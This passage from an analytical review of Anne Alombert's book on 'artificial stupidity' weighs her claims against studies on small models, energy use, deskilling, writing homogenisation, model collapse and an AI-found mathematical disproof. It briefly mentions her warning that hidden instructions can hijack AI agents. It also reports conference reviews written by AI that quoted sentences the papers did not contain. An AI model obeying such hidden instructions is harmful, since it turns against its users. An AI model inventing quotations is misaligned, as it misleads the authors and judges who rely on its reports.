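In the 2026 conversation, Alombert called these platforms more innovative than ChatGPT. She argued that nobody could write an encyclopedia with millions of contributors in the age of print, whereas people could already write novels and recipes before ChatGPT. The comparison is unfair because people also had encyclopedias before Wikipedia, which changed how they were made. A chatbot that answers a beginner's tenth follow-up question about a contract is new in the same sense.

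The five platforms also do not meet most of the demand for chatbots. Pol.is and Tournesol, for example, cannot help someone with a letter to the tax office. Even with money from the proposed common fund, such platforms would mostly exist alongside generative AI, so Alombert also needs a position on generative AI itself.

### Small models and Lumo

Her position, or at least her emphasis, seems to have shifted. Bietlot reports that she wants research on "AI in the general interest" to leave generative systems aside. In June 2026, however, she recommended small, specialised and frugal generative models. They would run locally, learn from controlled data and automate only tasks that people had collectively decided to automate. She also expects them to be more secure, and warned that hidden instructions can hijack AI agents.

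Taken literally, the two positions conflict, because a small language model is still generative AI. They fit together if Alombert is rejecting only the general-purpose chatbot and the race to build more powerful ones, which is probably what she means. But then a model's size is not what matters, because a small model on a laptop can write a student's essay as readily as ChatGPT can. The collective decision about which tasks to automate would protect the student, and Alombert didn't say whether a school, a profession or a parliament should make it.

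In his analysis for Smart, Bietlot disagrees with leaving generative AI aside. Hugues Bersini, a computer scientist in Brussels, advises his students to return to simpler algorithms that people can understand and control, but admits that most of the students choose generative tools. Bietlot argues that since the rest of the population does too, there should be collective and democratic versions of generative AI.

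Bietlot's example is Lumo, an assistant that the Swiss company Proton launched in July 2025. Proton keeps no record of users' requests and encrypts saved conversations so that only the user can read them. Lumo sends each request to whichever of several small open-source models suits it best, which saves energy and money. Subscriptions and Proton's other products pay for it, and Proton's main shareholder is a foundation. Bietlot also credits Lumo with stating its limits and advising users on how to search for themselves. He still wants people to use large language models much less.

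Bietlot's example, Lumo, weakens the argument that competing with the giants is futile, because Proton did not have to train a giant model of its own. Lumo also meets several of Alombert's demands about business models, which makes it a better option for people who are going to use a chatbot anyway. But it isn't a contributory technology in her sense, because although its users may improve the code, they ordinarily ask for a text and receive one, as they would from ChatGPT. Her complaint about extraction also applies to Lumo, since the developers of open-source models generally train them on other people's writing too.

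### Who would bring the change about

Lemoine read the end of the book as a call for a new industrial civilisation and asked Alombert how anyone could achieve it. He wondered whether irony, humour and subversion might help, as they had helped French artists from Flaubert to the Surrealists respond to the stupidity of their time.

Alombert took up the idea of subversion and described a tool she had developed with colleagues in information science and a programmer. It automatically transcribes recorded speech, so a researcher can search a collection of videos for a word and jump to the moment when somebody says it. A chatbot might summarise the videos and spare the researcher from watching them, but this tool finds the relevant passages and leaves the researcher to interpret them. She added that public institutions develop such tools to spread knowledge, whereas private companies want users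 to become dependent.

The tool is a good example of what Alombert means by a different function. The two uses are close, however, since anybody could paste the transcript into a chatbot and ask for a summary. The tool also only partly answers Lemoine, who had asked how an industry could change direction, because it shows only that a few academics can build something useful. The taxes and rules Alombert proposes for platforms are a better answer, though they depend on governments that have so far adopted few of them.

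Lemoine and Verdier hope that the market will help bring this alternative about. Lemoine pointed out that a model with 3 to 7 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) can run on a personal computer, and that the chipmaker Nvidia wants to bring AI to ordinary PCs by 2030. Verdier argued that factories, farmers and lawyers need models specialized in their own business, not models that cover everything about everyone, and that the data for these specialized models are not in Silicon Valley. The market could well spread small models, but it gives nobody a reason to make them contributory, because an employer can use a local model to replace a clerk as easily as to assist one.

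### Cost and energy

Alombert's case for small models also rests on her prediction, made in June 2026, that pursuing artificial general intelligence will prove economically and ecologically unsustainable in the long run.

The economic claim looks weak. Stanford University's AI Index for 2025 found that the price of answers roughly as good as the first ChatGPT's fell from $20 to 7 cents per million tokens (words or pieces of words) between November 2022 and October 2024. Prices for a given level of performance were still falling fast in 2026. The companies that build the largest models may nevertheless spend more on data centres than they ever earn back. That would ruin some investors, but people could keep using the many models that developers have already published.

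She has a better case on ecology. Smart, drawing on figures that *Le Monde* compiled in December 2025, says data centres use about 1.5% of the world's electricity and expects their use to triple by 2030. In 2023 they used as much water as France withdraws for drinking water in a year, and that may double by 2030, although operators recycle much of it. In 2025 the International Energy Agency forecast a smaller rise in electricity use, to a little more than double. These figures cover all data-centre work, including email storage and video streaming, but AI drives much of the growth.

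Total electricity consumption can rise even when each answer uses less. If each answer takes a tenth of the electricity and people ask for twenty times as many, consumption doubles. Still, even if data centres tripled their consumption, they would use less than 5% of the world's electricity. Whether that is sustainable depends largely on how power companies generate the electricity, so the figures support calling the consumption "heavy and growing" better than calling it "unsustainable".

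Small models have meanwhile become much more capable. According to the same Stanford report, the smallest model to score above 60% on a broad exam-style test had 540 billion parameters in 2022 and 3.8 billion in 2024, small enough to run on Lemoine's personal computer. Alombert's advice is therefore practical for transcribing speech or sorting letters, and it should save energy on each task, but the largest models remain well ahead on long and difficult work.

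But part of the progress in small models comes from large ones. Developers often train a small model to imitate a large one's answers, a technique called distillation. Lemoine told Alombert that the White House was fighting the use of this technique on American models. If companies stopped building large models, small ones would lose an important source of new abilities.

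## How readers responded, and the evidence on the disputed claims

Mathieu Bietlot called *De la bêtise artificielle* an excellent little book, and his December 2025 analysis for Smart draws on it throughout. He is harsher than Alombert about capitalism. He compares machine learning to Taylorism, the practice of dividing factory work into small repeated motions, and sees the danger in a logic that reduces everything to calculation. He pairs the book with one by the novelist Alain Damasio, who wants people to accept that their identity will change along with the things they make. His one open disagreement with Alombert is that he wants democratic generative AI, while she would leave the field alone.

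Philippe Lemoine and Henri Verdier were also friendly. Verdier placed Alombert's books in the French tradition of philosophy of science and technology. Lemoine admired her line about idiomatic singularities and was particularly interested in her argument that AI empties language of its symbolic role. But he was surprised that a book so concerned with symbols and mirrors never cited the psychoanalyst Jacques Lacan. Alombert replied that she doesn't know Lacan well enough.

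One Belgian analysis and one French conversation are too few to show how critics in general received the book, and neither is a review in the French press. The other items are publicity or interviews, and none contains an assessment of the book. Écritures numériques and Alombert announced public events, and Alombert, Giraud and Pontoizeau (2026) published an interview, *Entretien avec Anne Alombert et Gaël Giraud*, in a journal of political psychology.

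### Why only the poison?

Alombert told Lemoine that she chose a provocative title to counter sales talk, which does not establish whether the title is accurate. She also gave Lemoine and Verdier a better reason, arguing that algorithms can be either remedy or poison, but that generative AI as the digital giants now deploy it rests on an "intrinsically toxic" industrial and economic model. On this view, the title applies to one kind of product, while the technology behind it can still be either remedy or poison.

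Later in the conversation, she softened the verdict. Lemoine asked whether AI could help people who lack the manners and turns of phrase that employers expect. Alombert supposed that it could, to some extent, for people who have trouble with a language or a style. But she would rather make society more inclusive, and she warned that the free versions may not stay free. Still, an immigrant who gets a job interview thanks to a letter that AI helped to phrase has benefited from the product that the title condemns, so the title needs evidence that the harms are larger than such benefits.

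Such evidence takes time to collect. Lemoine pointed out that nearly three thousand years separate the invention of writing from Socrates' worries about it. Alombert's own comparison is with alphabetic writing in Greece, which was only a few centuries old by Socrates' time. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and most experiments on its users cover weeks or months.

### What the MIT study found

Alombert relies on a preprint from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Kosmyna and colleagues, 2025), for her claim that delegation destroys skill. The study divided 54 adults from universities around Boston into three groups of 18, which wrote essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or with no tools. Each person wrote three essays in separate sessions over several months, with 20 minutes for each, while electrodes on the scalp recorded the brain's electrical activity.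 In a fourth session, nine people who had used ChatGPT wrote without it, and nine who had written unaided used it.

After the first essay, 15 of the 18 ChatGPT users had trouble quoting from what they had just written, compared with two of 18 in each of the other groups. The gap narrowed in later sessions, presumably because people now expected the question. The ChatGPT group also had the weakest "connectivity", a measure of how closely signals from different parts of the brain are related. In the fourth session, seven of the nine people who had stopped using ChatGPT failed to quote from their essay, compared with one of the nine who had switched to it.

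In that last comparison, the people who could quote were the ones using ChatGPT. They had already written three essays by themselves, and the fourth was on a topic they had written about before. The result fits Alombert's advice to learn with a pencil first, though nine people are far too few to show that the advice is right.

Alombert reads more into the study. She told Lemoine that certain areas of the brain are no longer active when people use ChatGPT, and that people who are used to it find it much harder to write alone. She allowed that the study may not be representative. The design is a bigger problem than the sample, because Kosmyna and colleagues never showed that anybody wrote worse than before. The nine who gave up ChatGPT had less practice writing unaided than the comparison group, and three short essays are hardly enough to form a habit. Weaker connectivity while using a tool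 isn't damage either, and people doing sums with a calculator would probably show something similar.

In a published comment on the MIT study, Stankovic and colleagues (2026) criticised the small sample, the analysis of the brain recordings and the inconsistent reporting of the results. The MIT team asked journalists not to write that ChatGPT makes people "stupid". Alombert's title, which translates as *On Artificial Stupidity*, invokes the same idea, although her book uses the word in a different sense.

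### Better evidence, and Verdier's students

A much larger experiment gives Alombert firmer support. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, Bastani and colleagues (2025) studied nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish high school. After the same mathematics lessons, the pupils practised with their notes and textbook, with an ordinary chatbot running on GPT-4, or with a version that teachers had set up to give hints without giving away answers. The ordinary chatbot raised marks on the practice problems by 48%. But in a later exam without AI, the pupils who had used it scored 17% lower than those who had used only their notes and textbook, and didn't notice that they had learned less.

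The teachers' version, which gave hints, raised practice marks by 127%. Those pupils did about as well in the exam as the ones with books, so the hints removed the harm but produced no lasting gain.

This bears on Verdier's students, who, with Alombert's approval, have a chatbot coach them for exams. Such coaching can work. Kestin and colleagues (2025), in *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning*, taught 194 Harvard physics students one lesson with an AI tutor at home and another in class. The students learned about twice as much with the tutor, in less time, although they were tested straight after the lesson. But the instructors had given the tutor written solutions and told it to reveal one step at a time. Verdier's students have to make themselves work step by step. Many of the Turkish pupils, given an ordinary chatbot, asked it for the answer.

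The two experiments therefore give more support to Alombert's general view, that much of a product's effect depends on its design, than to her quick agreement with Verdier.

She also wants teachers to change their grading to reward singular interpretations and collective work. Students would then have less reason to turn to AI, she argued, because nobody can automate what is singular and collective. This seems optimistic. A student can ask a chatbot for an unusual reading of *Madame Bovary*, and four students can hand in one generated text. A teacher would find out more by having the students defend their reading aloud. Verdier's comparison was with the French navy, whose officers begin their training on a sailing ship even though the navy has no plans to fight under sail. But the navy controls what its trainees practise on, while a university doesn't control what its students use when they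 write at home.

Adults learning something new show the same pattern as the Turkish pupils. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, a study from the AI company Anthropic, Shen and Tamkin (2026) had 52 programmers complete a task with a software library they didn't know. Those who could use an AI assistant were not significantly faster, and they averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for those who worked without one. Among those who used the assistant, the programmers who asked it to explain things did much better on the quiz than those who let it write the code.

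The evidence so far concerns skills that people fail to acquire. Proletarianisation also covers the loss of skills that people already have, for which there is less evidence. The best-known study is *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025), which examined four Polish centres that had introduced software to highlight possible growths on the screen. Before the software was introduced, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of examinations. Afterwards, they found one in 22.4% of the examinations they did without it. The doctors were experienced, and the drop came within months. But the centres had not assigned patients at random, so a heavier workload or a different mix of patients could explain part of the drop. The software was also not generative AI, though the study is still closer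 to what Alombert fears than the MIT study is.

Social pressure may protect some skills. Verdier overheard his twenty-year-old daughter call a man a real bastard for writing his break-up letter with ChatGPT, and wondered whether young people would invent a new ethics. People may well go on writing the letters that matter most to them. But most adults keep in practice by writing reports and applications, which they might still leave to AI.

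### Weather forecasts and autocomplete

Alombert's answer to Lemoine's question about thunderstorms, that a phone's prediction changes what its user writes, is one that researchers can test.

Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2025), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, had 118 people in India and the United States write short texts on subjects such as food and festivals, some of them with an autocomplete tool. With the tool, the Indian participants' texts became more like the Americans'. Someone who typed "S" for the Bollywood star Shah Rukh Khan might be offered Shaquille O'Neal or Scarlett Johansson. The Indian participants accepted more suggestions than the Americans but saved less time, partly because they had to correct the suggestions they accepted. This is almost exactly the mechanism Alombert described to Lemoine, and it differs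 from a weather forecast, which doesn't change the weather.

The tool can continue to influence people after they stop using it. In *Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication*, Yakura and colleagues (2024) examined recorded academic talks on YouTube and found that speakers used words typical of ChatGPT, such as "delve", more often after its release. Some speakers were no doubt reading scripts that ChatGPT had helped to write, and the spread of a few fashionable words is a small loss in any case.

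Sameness of ideas would matter more. For *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) asked 293 people to write very short stories and let some of them get ideas from GPT-4 first. Readers rated the stories by this group as more creative, and the least creative writers gained the most, but the stories that drew on AI ideas were more similar to one another. Each writer had a good reason to take the help, even though it made the collection less varied. Alombert's definition of *bêtise* as a collective loss fits this result better than anything in the MIT study.

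Her explanation of the effect, which attributes uniformity to the calculation of probabilities, is less well supported. In *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?*, Padmakumar and He (2024) had people write essays with GPT-3, which continues text, or with InstructGPT, a version that OpenAI had trained further on people's ratings of its answers. Both models predict words, but only InstructGPT made the essays more alike. The training that makes a chatbot agreeable and helpful is therefore a more likely cause than prediction itself, and companies could change that training if they had a reason to.

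Breaking up the near-monopolies may not be enough to restore variety. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang and colleagues (2025) compared many models' answers to open-ended requests. When they asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, most of the answers were versions of "time is a river" or "time is a weaver". A user who switches from one company to another may therefore get much the same answer.

Not all experiments have found that AI makes people's ideas more alike. In *How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas*, Ashkinaze and colleagues (2024) showed more than 800 people examples of ideas before asking for their own. When many of the examples came from AI, the ideas as a whole became more diverse, though individual ideas were no more creative. The participants had to think of something different from the examples. Alombert could fairly point out that autocomplete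 is instead designed for people to accept its suggestions.

### Models trained on their own output

Lemoine compared the web's data to overfarmed soil, and Alombert agreed completely. The book cites Shumailov and colleagues' 2024 *Nature* article on model collapse, *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*.

In their explanation, rare cases disappear first because each new model learns from a limited sample. Suppose an unusual word makes up 1% of a text, and a new model learns from a sample of only 100 words. The chance that the word doesn't appear in the sample is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. If it doesn't appear, the new model will not produce it, and neither will any model trained on its output. Every generation repeats the risk, so common cases replace the rare ones. Errors in each model's approximation add to the loss.

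Shumailov and colleagues tested this with a small language model of 125 million parameters. They trained it on Wikipedia articles, had it generate a replacement for the whole training text, trained the next model on that, and so on. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval church architecture produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. But the models deteriorated far less when the researchers kept 10% of the original text in each round.

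In the 2026 conversation, Alombert called the *Nature* result "model autophagy disorder". That name comes from a different paper, Alemohammad and colleagues' *Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD* (2023), whose experiments used image generators. Models trained only on generated images quickly lost quality or variety. Models that also kept a fixed set of real images declined more slowly, and models that received enough new real images in every round stayed stable.

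Both papers describe what happens when real data run short. On the actual web, old pages mostly remain when new ones appear. Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, worked out the difference for a simple statistical model, linear regression. If each generation's data replace the last, the error that comes from noise grows in proportion to the number of generations, so after ten rounds it is ten times what it was after one. If the data accumulate instead, each round adds less than the one before, because its output is a smaller share of the total. The error after *n* rounds is then at most

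1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/*n*²

times the original. After ten rounds this comes to 1.55, and however long the process continues it never passes π²/6, or about 1.64. Their experiments with small language models and image generators agreed: replacing the data led to collapse and accumulating them did not.

Generated data can still do harm. *Strong Model Collapse* (Dohmatob et al., 2024) shows mathematically that even a 1% share of synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows. The result assumes that nobody selects the data. In practice, companies filter what they collect, and they also deliberately generate training material and keep what passes a check. Models have kept improving through 2026 while the web has filled with their output. Alombert's warning that the cultural resources "will soon be exhausted" looks wrong if it means that models are about to get worse.

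The claim may be right about people, who have to read the generated text. Alombert mentioned a report in *The Atlantic* about a large machine-learning conference in 2026 that received more submissions than its organisers could handle, many of them generated. The organisers turned to AI for the reviewing, and some researchers got reviews that quoted sentences their papers did not contain. Verdier had heard of a student who received the top mark because the same AI had written and read the paper. In both cases, the volume of text overwhelmed the people who were supposed to judge it, even without model collapse.

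### A new theorem

Alombert lists new theorems among the exceptions through which culture develops. In May 2026, a few weeks before the conversation appeared, an OpenAI model produced such a theorem by disproving a conjecture that the mathematician Paul Erdős had made in 1946.

The conjecture concerns how many pairs among *n* points on a flat surface can lie exactly one unit apart. Points spaced one unit apart in a row give *n* − 1 pairs, and a square grid gives almost 2*n*. Erdős found that a larger grid, shrunk by the right amount, does slightly better because many pairs then fall at distance one. He conjectured that no arrangement could give many more. More exactly, for any number ε above zero, the count should stay below *n*¹⁺ᵋ once *n* is large enough. The model proved that this bound fails for some ε. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI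 shifts the boundary of automated reasoning…* (2026).

Mathematicians had believed the conjecture for decades, so the most probable continuation of what they had written was that it was true. A system that could only produce the most probable continuation would not have refuted it. The refutation therefore counts heavily against Alombert's statement that algorithms always predict what is most probable.

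A model's originality in mathematics counts less against Alombert's fear that users will grow alike. A proof is either valid or not, so developers can train a model on problems where attempts can be checked, and the training can favor even an improbable attempt if it is correct. Nobody has a similar check for a metaphor about time. For writing like this, companies train their models on what raters like, and raters tend to like the familiar comparison of time to a river. A model can therefore write dull prose even if its mathematics is original, and its prose reaches many more people.

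But machines can also make people more inventive. In 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go, partly with a move that it calculated a human player had a one in ten thousand chance of making. *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin et al., 2023) analysed 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021. After such programs appeared, the professionals made better decisions and played more moves that nobody had tried before. They still had to play their own games without the program, and someone who accepts a suggested sentence doesn't get that kind of practice. Alombert's own list includes new ways of playing a game, and machines have helped Go players find more of them, though she might object that a machine's theorem expresses nobody's way of thinking.
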